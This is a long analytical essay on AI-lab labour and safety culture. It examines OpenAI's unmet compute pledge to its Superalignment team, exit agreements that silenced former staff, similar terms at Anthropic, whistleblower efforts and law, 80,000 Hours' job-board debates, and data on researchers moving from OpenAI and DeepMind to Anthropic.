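The pledge affected where people worked whether or not OpenAI funded it. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that it had been "a pretty effective retention tool". A candidate has reason to treat such a promise partly as recruitment, even when the person making it is sincere. Leike himself had expected to be able to get more than 20%. Anyone who asked him about compute in 2023 would have got an honest answer that turned out to be badly wrong, because other people controlled the budget.

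A candidate would have learned more by asking how many processor-hours the team had for the coming year, on which chips, and who could take them away. Researchers already on the team could have said how often managers granted their requests for more compute. The candidate might also have asked what would happen if the team's most senior supporter left. Sutskever lost his influence within five months of the launch, and five of Kahn's six sources thought the team's access to compute got worse as a result.

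Even the reported share may have been a lot of compute by outside standards. The New Yorker valued the 20% at potentially more than a billion dollars. At that rate, 1% to 2% would be worth $50 million to $100 million, at least five times the whole budget of the Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers. Someone who knew about the reported shortfall could still reasonably have chosen OpenAI over a university.

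This evidence is less helpful for choosing between OpenAI and Anthropic, because none of it covers how much compute Anthropic gave its own alignment researchers. The broken expectations were a reason to discount OpenAI's promises, which made it less attractive, but they weren't evidence that a rival would provide more compute. Leike presumably expected better support when he moved to Anthropic, but he had also expected better support from OpenAI than he got.

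## The exit agreements that kept former staff silent

Kahn's sources on the compute shortage were anonymous partly because they feared losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing staff they could lose this equity unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Piper (2024) revealed the practice in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* on 17 May, the day Leike explained his resignation. She published the documents themselves five days later.

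### What OpenAI asked people to sign

OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity, often worth millions of dollars by the time they left. The documents show how the company used that equity to get departing staff to sign exit agreements.

1. OpenAI's equity terms required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is normally just a waiver of legal claims, so even an employee who read the terms closely on joining had little reason to expect more.
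2. The release that OpenAI gave people when they left was much longer. It included a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. In return they got only the equity they already had.
3. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that the company was doing things "by the book".
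4. Signers had to keep the terms confidential "now and forever". Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.
5. One person refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him he would be shut out of future tender offers, the occasional sales at which staff of a private company can turn their shares into cash.

The agreement also made signers liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke it. A California employment lawyer told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Most former employees gave in to the pressure and signed.

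The clauses also applied to private conversations. According to extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, signers could not make disparaging statements to "any third party" in a way reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation. A third party would include a candidate who called a former employee to ask what the company was like. Another clause barred signers from interfering with OpenAI's relationship with "current or prospective employees". Hilton, who had signed one of these agreements, thought this clause was meant only to stop people from taking away OpenAI's business relationships. But a cautious person with a week to decide might well have read it as a ban on warning candidates off.

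### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo left without signing the exit agreement. He said in a LessWrong thread started by the user simeon_c that the equity at stake was probably about 85% of his family's net worth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts its value at nearly $2 million. Together the figures imply that the family would have had around $350,000 left without the equity, though Kokotajlo said it was hard to value.

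He still was not entirely free to speak, because the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined continued to cover what he had learned at work. By refusing the second agreement, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI in other ways, such as by giving his opinion of its public conduct. He did not yet know what he wanted to say, and he was "a bit scared of media attention".

Others in the thread asked whether he could have done more good by signing and giving the money away. One person replied that a secret promise not to criticise a frontier lab should disqualify someone from leading AI safety or policy work, so for anyone likely to do such work, the freedom to criticise was worth more than the money. Another participant, who had signed at least three confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, defended ordinary agreements of that kind but thought non-disparagement agreements were far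 worse.

Kokotajlo expected to lose the money when he made his decision. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after the press coverage and said it would not cancel anyone's vested equity, even that of people who had refused to sign.

### What Altman and other executives knew

Altman apologised on 18 May, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. He said that he had not known about the provision but should have, and that this was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running the company. Kwon told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

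The documents made these statements harder to believe. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held staff equity, which included several passages allowing OpenAI to cancel a former employee's equity or block its sale. Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know. OpenAI did not answer when Piper asked about the contradiction.

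Altman had the chance to know because he signed the documents, but that doesn't prove he read the passages, since chief executives sign many long, lawyer-drafted documents. Kwon has less of an excuse, because the condition was explicit in his letter. The staff who handled departures clearly knew, since they were emailing people about it that spring. By Kwon's account, the company noticed the problem around mid-April, but it changed the terms only after Vox published them.

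Altman's claim that OpenAI never took anyone's equity may well be true, but a company rarely has to carry out a threat that nearly everyone gives in to. Anyone barred from selling shares in every tender offer would also still technically own them.

### How far OpenAI released former staff

On 22 May OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and would release former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also promised not to criticise them.

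Outsiders couldn't easily check this because anyone still under the agreement wasn't allowed to say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed. Only five had publicly reported being released. The post asked everyone free of the agreement to say so, which would make the silence of the rest more informative.

Piper replied that she was quite confident OpenAI had released people widely. She had heard from many former employees, and apart from those with mutual agreements, she knew of nobody who signed after 2019 and didn't get the email. People who signed before 2019 sometimes had to ask to be released. One of them said he had kept quiet about his release because he thought he still couldn't mention the original agreement. He asked OpenAI for permission to mention it, and OpenAI agreed.

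Piper said the exception for mutual agreements covered Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. Sutskever's warm farewell is therefore weaker evidence of what he thought than it first seemed, although a non-disparagement clause doesn't require anyone to offer praise. If Piper was right about Anthropic, some of the people best placed to explain why they left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 were still not free to criticise it, so we can't infer much from their public politeness about whether they left because of a quarrel.

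### Why silence was weak evidence

Suppose 100 people have left a company and none has criticised it in public. How much this should reassure a job candidate depends on how likely an unhappy former employee would have been to speak.

Suppose half of the 100 were unhappy, and each of those 50 would have had a 20% chance of criticising the company without an agreement. If they decided independently, the chance that all 50 would stay silent would be about 1 in 70,000, so silence would be strong evidence that far fewer than half were unhappy. If an exit agreement cut each person's chance of speaking to 2%, the chance of total silence would rise to 36%, and the candidate would learn very little from it. These numbers are invented, and real people influence one another, but the example shows how an agreement can remove most of the information in a group's silence.

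One person's silence reveals little about their views even without an agreement because, as Hilton pointed out, most people never publicly criticise a former employer. He also thought some signers hadn't noticed the clause. So the silence of OpenAI's 500 or so possible signers doesn't show that most of them were critics waiting to speak. Few of them came forward with complaints after the release, which is modest evidence that most were not.

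Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, also doubted that the clause had been the main restraint. She had signed the agreement but assumed it didn't cover reasonable criticism, and fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. She thought three other things did more to discourage criticism of AI companies:

- Confidentiality agreements cover most of what an insider could usefully reveal.
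- Companies have informal ways to punish critics, such as collaborating less with them or making life harder for their friends who still work there.
- Many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners.

If Barnes is right, removing the clause helped less than it might seem to. All three restraints remained in place, and they also apply to Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

A candidate could ask former employees whether any agreement limits what they can say, and treat an evasive answer as a warning. Before accepting an offer, the candidate could also ask to see the papers they would have to sign on leaving. The candidate has the most leverage then, because the company wants them to accept.

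### Anthropic's own agreements

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too. Around the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he was confident, from private information, that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant financial incentive to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied in early July that Anthropic had included these terms by default in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June.

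McCandlish also said that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could disclose them. A former employee replied that his own agreement had very explicitly barred him from disclosing it. Anthropic then said it was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements, and that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who was affected | Most people who left, though some never got the agreement | People offered severance, plus some staff outside the US |
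| Cost of refusing | Vested equity, or the chance to sell it | Severance pay |
| Secrecy | Signers could not reveal the agreement | At least some signers could not reveal it |
| Remedy for past signers | Release from the clause, unless it was mutual | Freedom to reveal the agreement, and no enforcement against safety concerns |

OpenAI put far more pressure on people. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and anyone who turns it down loses a few weeks' or months' pay they hadn't yet earned. One researcher who left Anthropic in June 2023 said the company never offered him such an agreement. A startup founder in the discussion said both clauses were standard in the severance templates he had received from a law firm and an investor.

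The two companies were much closer on secrecy, and Habryka thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad. OpenAI's remedy went further, releasing most former staff from the clause altogether, while Anthropic's general promise covered only safety concerns. Anthropic did release at least one former employee completely and told others to email if they had concerns.

Anthropic also said nothing publicly about its own terms while OpenAI was being criticized for its contracts. Someone who chose Anthropic in June 2024 because of OpenAI's exit agreements had good reason to object to the equity threat, but could not have known that Anthropic had secret non-disparagement agreements of its own.

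Jacob Coxon later quit Anthropic after four months and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. He left two months before any of his equity vested, so leaving cost him money. His resignation resembles Kokotajlo's but differs in an important way, because people who quit a company normally forfeit unvested equity whether or not they criticise it.

### The "right to warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

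On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, including Kokotajlo, Saunders and Hilton, and two were from Google DeepMind. The four who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously. No current Anthropic employee signed, though Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind signatories, had previously worked at Anthropic.

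They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because these laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers of advanced AI were not yet illegal. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested equity.
2. An anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
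3. A culture in which staff can raise concerns publicly, so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had already largely conceded the first principle. The fourth was much harder for a company to accept, because employees might have to judge for themselves whether the other processes had failed. The signatories tried to limit this by agreeing that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first.

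OpenAI whistleblowers then filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which has rules against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for disclosures to the SEC, according to Whistleblower Network News. In a letter dated 1 July, they asked the agency to investigate OpenAI's earlier agreements and review the company's efforts to fix them, Reuters reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024).

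Senator Chuck Grassley obtained the letter and wrote to Altman on 1 August. Grassley (2024) asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive language and requested copies of the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought to give information to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had let them. The complaint was only an allegation, but it raised a separate problem from the one OpenAI had fixed in May, because someone who is free to criticise a company may still be unsure whether they can show a regulator confidential documents.

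### Legal protection in 2026

California has since passed the first significant protection written for AI workers as part of its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to have an anonymous reporting channel. But it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualified. An alignment researcher who tests models before release probably qualifies, but one who studies how to supervise future systems may not.

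Congress had still not passed an equivalent federal law in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to strengthen the pending proposals. They also pointed out how hard retaliation is to prove. OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive that January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objection and gave another reason, which she denied.

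Federal legislation could also weaken California's whistleblower rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws. Whether the whistleblower rules would survive depends on the bill's final wording. Until that is settled, much of an AI researcher's freedom to speak depends on their contract and on whether their employer keeps its promises.

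## How career advisers and candidates responded

By July 2024 the closure of the Superalignment team, the disputed compute pledge and the exit agreements were all public, and career advisers had to decide whether to keep sending readers to OpenAI. 80,000 Hours left the fullest record of such a decision. It runs a job board that lists jobs it thinks could help with the world's most pressing problems. Many of the board's users come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good.

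In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, posted on 3 July, the forum user Raemon (2024) asked the charity to stop advertising OpenAI's vacancies. Conor Barnes, who ran the board, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise work on existential safety. He had already cut the listings after the news stories of about a month earlier, and the board now carried only OpenAI's information-security and direct safety jobs, a small share of the company's advertised vacancies.

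80,000 Hours had therefore reacted to the events of that spring before Raemon asked it to. The cut was a change of policy. As late as February 2024, a staff member had written that working at a lab, "even in non-safety roles", could be the best career step for some readers, and that this was the main reason the board listed such jobs. A critic who had complained about the listings since 2023 quoted that passage in the discussion and pointed out that it had taken the loss of the whole Superalignment team to change the policy.

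### Were the safety jobs real?

Raemon thought a few people could do good at OpenAI if they understood the company's politics, kept their own judgement under social pressure, and could tell long-term safety research from product work. He doubted that even one effective altruist in a hundred was good enough at this, and thought those few would rarely find their jobs through a public board.

His main worry was safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary commercial work as safety work to improve a company's reputation. His example was an advertisement for a researcher in alignment science. Most of the listed duties, such as writing code to train models and running experiments, would suit a job making models more capable just as well. He put a 60% chance on its being mostly that kind of job. He also thought an outsider could not easily tell which of these was true:

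- Work on current models was teaching OpenAI's researchers things they would need for aligning much more capable ones.
- The researchers sincerely believed this but were wrong.
- OpenAI called the work alignment because it was good publicity.

Barnes relied more on how OpenAI described each team. The alignment science team's stated purpose was to make AI systems follow human intent even when people could no longer supervise them directly, and he did not expect that to be a straightforward lie. He admitted that the teams might lack resources and that safety work on the Safety Systems team might blend into product work. He had already declined to list some other OpenAI jobs because he doubted they were really about safety.

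Raemon replied that the 20% pledge had also been a written statement. That was a good reason to discount what OpenAI wrote, but the pledge was about resources, and a team can be given far too little compute and still be doing the work in its description. The Superalignment team had been in roughly that position.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* shared some second-hand knowledge of what happened to staff after OpenAI hired them. One said they would be shocked if people hired for the advertised job were pushed into capabilities research against their will. Another had heard that OpenAI staff were under a lot of pressure to make their safety work useful for products. A third had a friend who concluded, after careful thought, that their alignment work at OpenAI was good, then quit and within months was aghast at concerns they had earlier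 dismissed. If such changes of mind are common, asking current employees is a poor way to evaluate a job there, and so is planning to judge it from the inside.

80,000 Hours was not well placed to check either. It says in its job board's FAQ, still current in June 2026, that its staff normally spend less than a minute on the details of each job when the organisation and type of role are familiar. That is enough time to reject an obvious capabilities job, but not to detect that a well-written advertisement misrepresents the job.

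### What a listing implied

Barnes said the board did not endorse organisations. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another participant, thought many readers would assume that it did, because 80,000 Hours is known for helping people do good with their careers. He proposed splitting the board into one section for employers the charity was happy to endorse and another for jobs that might be valuable anywhere. He said he would change his mind if a survey found that fewer than about 10% of the board's users saw a listing as an endorsement.

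Habryka liked the idea of separate sections but wanted much blunter warnings. His draft compared taking a job at OpenAI to joining a large tobacco company in the hope of reducing its harm. On LessWrong, a community organiser considered boycotting 80,000 Hours until it added warnings, and telling others to do the same. She first wrote that OpenAI's whole safety team had quit, but later corrected this.

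A commenter called Elizabeth asked Barnes who would do good safety work at OpenAI but would learn of the job only from 80,000 Hours, given that OpenAI was the most publicised AI company in the world. She excluded security specialists, who might not think of applying to an AI company. Jeff Kaufman, who defended the general practice of listing good jobs at harmful organisations, was not convinced that anyone fit her description.

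However, if suitable candidates already knew about the jobs, as she argued, removing the advertisements would have kept few of them from applying, so the dispute could not have mattered much to OpenAI. Raemon agreed that the movement had no bargaining power over OpenAI, and cared more about how the listings affected people's understanding of the company.

### The case for good people in important jobs

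Barnes argued that some jobs were worth doing even at a reckless company. Even if OpenAI did not care about existential safety at all, he would still want good people on its security team to stop competitors from stealing its models. He also argued that safety research was valuable even if the researchers had little political power and ranked below people working on capabilities. Neither argument requires a new employee to change OpenAI's culture. Raemon didn't have a decisive answer on security and stopped pressing the point.

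Another commenter argued that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for people who cared about safety to take them. Raemon replied that someone who gets an offer is probably a little better than the next candidate, and that OpenAI was good at moving capable people into harmful work. He guessed that the average effect of joining was slightly harmful but close to zero. He also thought that the waves of departures in 2020–21 and 2024 showed how little safety-minded insiders could achieve there.

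That last inference is weaker than the rest. The departures showed that many people no longer thought it worthwhile to stay, but some left for other reasons, and those who remained may have thought they were making progress. Raemon knew and respected a couple of people still at OpenAI. He said he would not bet on Leike or Kokotajlo agreeing that everyone else should leave.

### What would have changed their minds

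Barnes said he would reconsider listing a team's jobs if it published no relevant safety research within about a year, if its research did not match its description, or if OpenAI rewrote its goals to focus less on safety. These tests were clear but easy for OpenAI to pass. A LessWrong user pointed out that the company had recently published papers on scalable oversight and on sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding interpretable features inside a model. A few papers a year can show that some real research is going on, but not whether the team has enough compute or whether the company uses the results.

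Raemon set a far higher bar. He would not be reassured by an apology from Altman or by a new version of the Superalignment team, because OpenAI could do the minimum needed to look good. Altman's departure would make him reconsider, though he called it a non-starter. He would also have taken some notice if Brockman and other senior leaders, or new board members, had:

- acknowledged how OpenAI had gone wrong, including over the exit agreements;
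- held Altman accountable for it; and
- named what would make them change their plans for building larger models.

Waiting for more evidence was therefore unlikely to settle the matter between the two men. If OpenAI kept publishing and kept its chief executive, each man would have been right, by his own test, to stay where he was.

### The same doubts about Anthropic

Participants in the discussion gave Anthropic only limited support. Raemon thought 80,000 Hours should not advertise Anthropic's jobs either, but he found that case less clear and suggested that a warning might be enough for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The critic who had complained since 2023 objected that the job board still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic while the company was competing to build more capable models. Another participant wanted effective altruists to stigmatise work at every AI company.

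The closest thing to a recommendation came from a LessWrong commenter, who thought a skilled and concerned newcomer could probably help most by supporting someone with good research vision. The commenter had the impression that such people were more common at Anthropic, "especially after the latest exodus", but was unsure about the company overall because, although it showed none of OpenAI's terrible signs, hardly anyone had known about most of those signs a year earlier.

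That comment shows how departures from OpenAI can also make Anthropic more attractive. A candidate who did not care about the pledge or the exit agreements could still prefer Anthropic in late 2024 because Leike had moved there and OpenAI had fewer senior alignment researchers to learn from. Even if that candidate later said they had joined for the colleagues, the departures would be part of the reason.

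### The job board from 2024 to 2026

Barnes rewrote the warning on OpenAI's listings twice that summer, and by 2026 it was much stronger.

| Date | What applicants read about OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Early July 2024 | OpenAI was in the news over its safety work |
| 5 July 2024 | 80,000 Hours recommended specific jobs there, and not necessarily any others |
| 8 August 2024 | The board "posted" specific jobs instead of recommending them, and mentioned concerns about doing harm and about OpenAI's HR practices |
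| March 2026 | 80,000 Hours did not recommend "almost any roles" there, because of OpenAI's record on safety and responsible development |

Barnes said the discussion had helped improve the August version. He also said the phrase about doing harm applied to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nanda welcomed the change but thought the link about HR practices led to the wrong story, an article about clauses that discouraged staff from talking to regulators. Nanda said he would first warn a friend who wanted to join OpenAI that it had threatened to take away stock that people had already earned.

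In a 2025 discussion, Barnes said the board had a rule against posting capabilities jobs at any frontier company. He also said it would not list a harmful job in the hope that a kinder person would take it and do less damage.

80,000 Hours changed its job listings less than its warnings. In March 2026 it still advertised 30 safety, policy and security jobs at OpenAI. It reasoned that OpenAI might build AGI within the next decade, in which case safety and security work there could be extremely important. It also invited anyone with an offer to get in touch for advice.

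80,000 Hours now attaches the same restriction to Anthropic's jobs. Its *Anthropic* page, also from 2026, lists 38 of them and accuses the frontier companies as a group of "gambling with our future". It advises readers to take a safety job at one only if they have a confident case for its impact and have checked that case with other people. The two job counts don't show which employer 80,000 Hours preferred, because they may come from different months and the companies have different numbers of vacancies. The wording is more informative, since only OpenAI's page criticizes the company's own record.

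Raemon had also appealed to similar job boards, but at least one did not do as he asked. In June 2026, *The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board* was advertising a $325,000 job modelling catastrophic risks for OpenAI's Preparedness team, labelled "direct high impact".

### The written advice

80,000 Hours also revised its longer guidance, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, in August 2024. The original 2023 article had described the leading labs as reasonably inclined towards safety. The new version's recommendation is "it's complicated", and it lists concerns about OpenAI alone: the board crisis, the team's missing compute and, in a later addition, OpenAI's effort to free its business from the direct control of its nonprofit. It has no such list for Anthropic, and cites the company's 2023 policy for managing the risks of more capable models as a good example that rivals followed.

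80,000 Hours told readers to investigate AI companies for themselves, and to give more weight to costly actions, such as large spending, than to statements. It cited AI Lab Watch, which scores companies' public behaviour on safety. Anthropic came first, but OpenAI was second, ahead of Google DeepMind. 80,000 Hours also expected commercial pressure to make the companies behave more alike over time.

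As in 2023, they cared more about the type of job than the employer. They rejected the argument that taking a harmful job does no extra harm because somebody else would otherwise take it. Companies that pay so much and hire so fast are probably short of talent, so one more good employee means more work gets done.

80,000 Hours discloses a conflict of interest in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. There is no sign that this shaped the advice, which included a warning about Anthropic in 2026.

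In 2026, 80,000 Hours advised people already working at frontier companies to use their position. *What should you do next?*, which accompanies a video about OpenAI, tells them that they have rare influence that may soon disappear. Its examples include OpenAI staff whose complaints about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. This is some evidence against Raemon's view that insiders can achieve little, although winning a concession on politics is different from getting compute for alignment research.

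### What candidates themselves said

All of this is good evidence of what advisers and a vocal community thought, but poor evidence of where people applied. Raemon's post scored 266 on the Effective Altruism Forum, where long-standing users' votes count for more, but Barnes's first reply defending the remaining listings was the highest-scoring comment, at 97. Nobody in that discussion identified themselves as an OpenAI employee or as considering a job there. The arguments for joining OpenAI anyway came from advisers and onlookers.

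Leike, Schulman and Brundage gave reasons for leaving OpenAI in 2024, but all three were senior and could choose among several good options. Their reasons may not apply to a new graduate with one offer, or to someone who had never worked at either company.

In a later post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles behind it. He was leaving the funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, after more than six years, so he was not being pushed out of a job at OpenAI. The role is specific to Anthropic's model and plausibly attracted him in its own right. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, though he wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

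Surveys could in principle reach people who never write such posts. 80,000 Hours based its advice on three surveys of people it regarded as experts. The first covered whether to take capabilities jobs, not which company to join. Testing the common explanation with a survey would require asking alignment researchers which offers they had, which one they took, and whether they would have chosen differently before May 2024.

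The job board's records might be better evidence of how candidates responded. In 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), Barnes's team reported that about 88% of users since the previous year's change of strategy had clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to advanced AI, but did not break the figure down by company. Clicks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety jobs before and after May 2024 would show whether users' interest shifted, although a click isn't an application and, if Elizabeth was right, the strongest candidates did not need the board.

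## How much of Anthropic's gain the departures explain

There seem to be no public counts of which job offers alignment researchers accepted and which they turned down. The closest substitute is data on where engineers move. SignalFire's annual report on tech hiring (2025) found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between Google DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic also had the highest retention rate, with 80% of its hires still there after two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

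SignalFire is a venture capital firm with about $3 billion under management, and promotes its data platform to the founders it invests in. None of the labs is among the investments it names, so it has no obvious reason to favour Anthropic, but it explained its methods only briefly. Its retention data come from public LinkedIn profiles, which people write themselves and often neglect. Jackson (2025) reports in *AI Giant With Highest Staff Retention Rate Is Not Google or Meta* that at least two engineers left Anthropic for Meta in 2025 without updating their public profiles. A count based on profiles would have listed both as still at Anthropic.

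A bigger problem is that the ratios describe engineers. SignalFire's later report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), defines the category by job title and includes software, infrastructure, data and machine-learning engineers. An alignment researcher with the title "research scientist" might not count, and those who did would be too few to affect the average much. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety that year, across every kind of organisation. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, follows 20,900 researchers and engineers at just ten companies. Even if all 600 worked at those ten companies, they would be about 3% of the total. The ratio for engineers would therefore have looked much the same whether all of OpenAI's alignment researchers had moved to Anthropic or none had.

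The retention figures also start too early to isolate the departures' effect. According to Jackson, they cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anyone hired before mid-May 2022 had finished their second year before OpenAI closed the Superalignment team, so some of the 13-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic must predate the departures. SignalFire did not break its figures down by year, so we can't tell whether the gap widened after May 2024.

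### What size and growth would produce anyway

If a large lab has 2,000 engineers, a small one has 500, and 1% of the engineers at each move to the other every year, then 20 people go from the large lab to the small one and five go the other way. The ratio is 4 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch.

SignalFire's ratios are probably plain counts of moves, not adjusted for headcount, although the phrase "8 times more likely" suggests a comparison of each engineer's chances. SignalFire mentions no adjustment in its method note. It also wrote that some of the imbalance was expected because DeepMind had a "larger, tenured team", and team size would not matter if it had divided by headcount. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, 8 to 1 would be only 2.7 to 1 per engineer.

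Vacancies matter as well as size, because the small lab can take 20 people from its rival only if it has enough openings. Suppose that engineers leave every lab at the same rate and don't care where they go next, so each lab hires leavers in proportion to its vacancies. The ratio of moves between two labs then equals the ratio of their hiring rates, or vacancies per existing engineer. If both labs in the example have 400 vacancies, the hiring rate is 80% at the small lab and 20% at the large one, so the ratio is again 4 to 1. If the small lab had only 100 vacancies, the moves in each direction would balance.

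Zeki's growth figures allow a rough version of this calculation for the real labs. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that research and engineering headcount had been growing by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind.

| | OpenAI to Anthropic | DeepMind to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio expected from growth alone | 152 ÷ 97, or about 1.6 | 152 ÷ 27, or about 5.6 |
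| SignalFire's ratio | 8 | nearly 11 |
| SignalFire's ratio divided by the expected one | about 5 | about 2 |

The calculation uses net growth, which leaves out people hired to replace those who left. The growth rates also run to 2026, past the end of SignalFire's data. Still, growth seems to explain much of DeepMind's ratio and rather little of OpenAI's.

### DeepMind as a comparison

DeepMind lost engineers to Anthropic at a ratio of 11 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 for OpenAI, even though it had no similar safety exodus. It closed no Superalignment team, and nobody accused it of breaking a compute pledge or threatening to take back equity. A lopsided ratio can therefore occur without a scandal, so OpenAI's ratio doesn't by itself show that the safety departures drove people to Anthropic.

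Adjusting for growth weakens this argument, since it leaves OpenAI with the larger unexplained gap. But DeepMind's ratio would probably have been even higher without its noncompete clauses. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote that DeepMind was reportedly barring some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months while still paying them. OpenAI's gap could also predate 2024. Anthropic's founders had quit OpenAI, so OpenAI's engineers had former colleagues at Anthropic to recruit them, and some of Anthropic's staff had already decided against working at OpenAI. Both factors would have skewed the ratio toward Anthropic even in 2023.

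The ratio also doesn't show how many people moved. Eleven engineers going one way and one coming back would give the same ratio as 110 and 10, and SignalFire did not publish the counts. DeepMind's retention rate was only two points below Anthropic's, so there was no mass departure from DeepMind.

Researchers can also leave a lab because they dislike its turn towards products, even if they have no view on safety. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of stock in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. Some researchers felt that work on Google's Gemini models had displaced the open-ended science they had joined to do. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" was about safety,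 but some of OpenAI's losses that look like a reaction to the events of 2024 may have come from a more ordinary dislike of product work.

### Newer counts of hiring and leaving

SignalFire did not update its lab-to-lab ratios in its next annual report (SignalFire, 2026). Zeki's data are newer and cover a group somewhat closer to alignment researchers, since they include research scientists. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering for every one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

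A fast-growing company will score well on this measure even if people leave it at an ordinary rate. We can roughly correct for that by combining Zeki's ratios with Zeki's growth rates. If Anthropic grows by 152 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and hires 22 for each one who leaves, about 7 of every 100 leave. The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21. Even after this correction, OpenAI seems to have lost people about three times as fast as Anthropic in 2025.

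However, SignalFire's August 2025 report found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were all growing their engineering teams two to three times as fast as they were losing people, which is hard to reconcile with Zeki's ratio of 22 to 1 at Anthropic. SignalFire and Zeki count different job titles and use different data, so perhaps both are right about what they measured. But Zeki's data show a fourfold difference between OpenAI and Anthropic that SignalFire's don't, which is a reason for caution. Zeki also works from public information and may miss people.

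Zeki's most useful figures are for people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. Anthropic hired 25% of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%. Most were presumably not reacting to anything that had happened to them at OpenAI, yet more chose Anthropic than OpenAI. OpenAI's reputation may have put some of them off. But Meta, which was recruiting with enormous pay packages, attracted nearly as many as Anthropic, so safety was probably not most people's main consideration.

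### Where MATS alumni went

Data on alignment researchers would be much better evidence, and the obvious source is the training programme MATS. It has trained more than 450 people since the winter of 2021–22, so its cohorts looked for work both before and after May 2024. A table of how many people each lab hired from each cohort would show whether Anthropic's share jumped, but no such table seems to be public.

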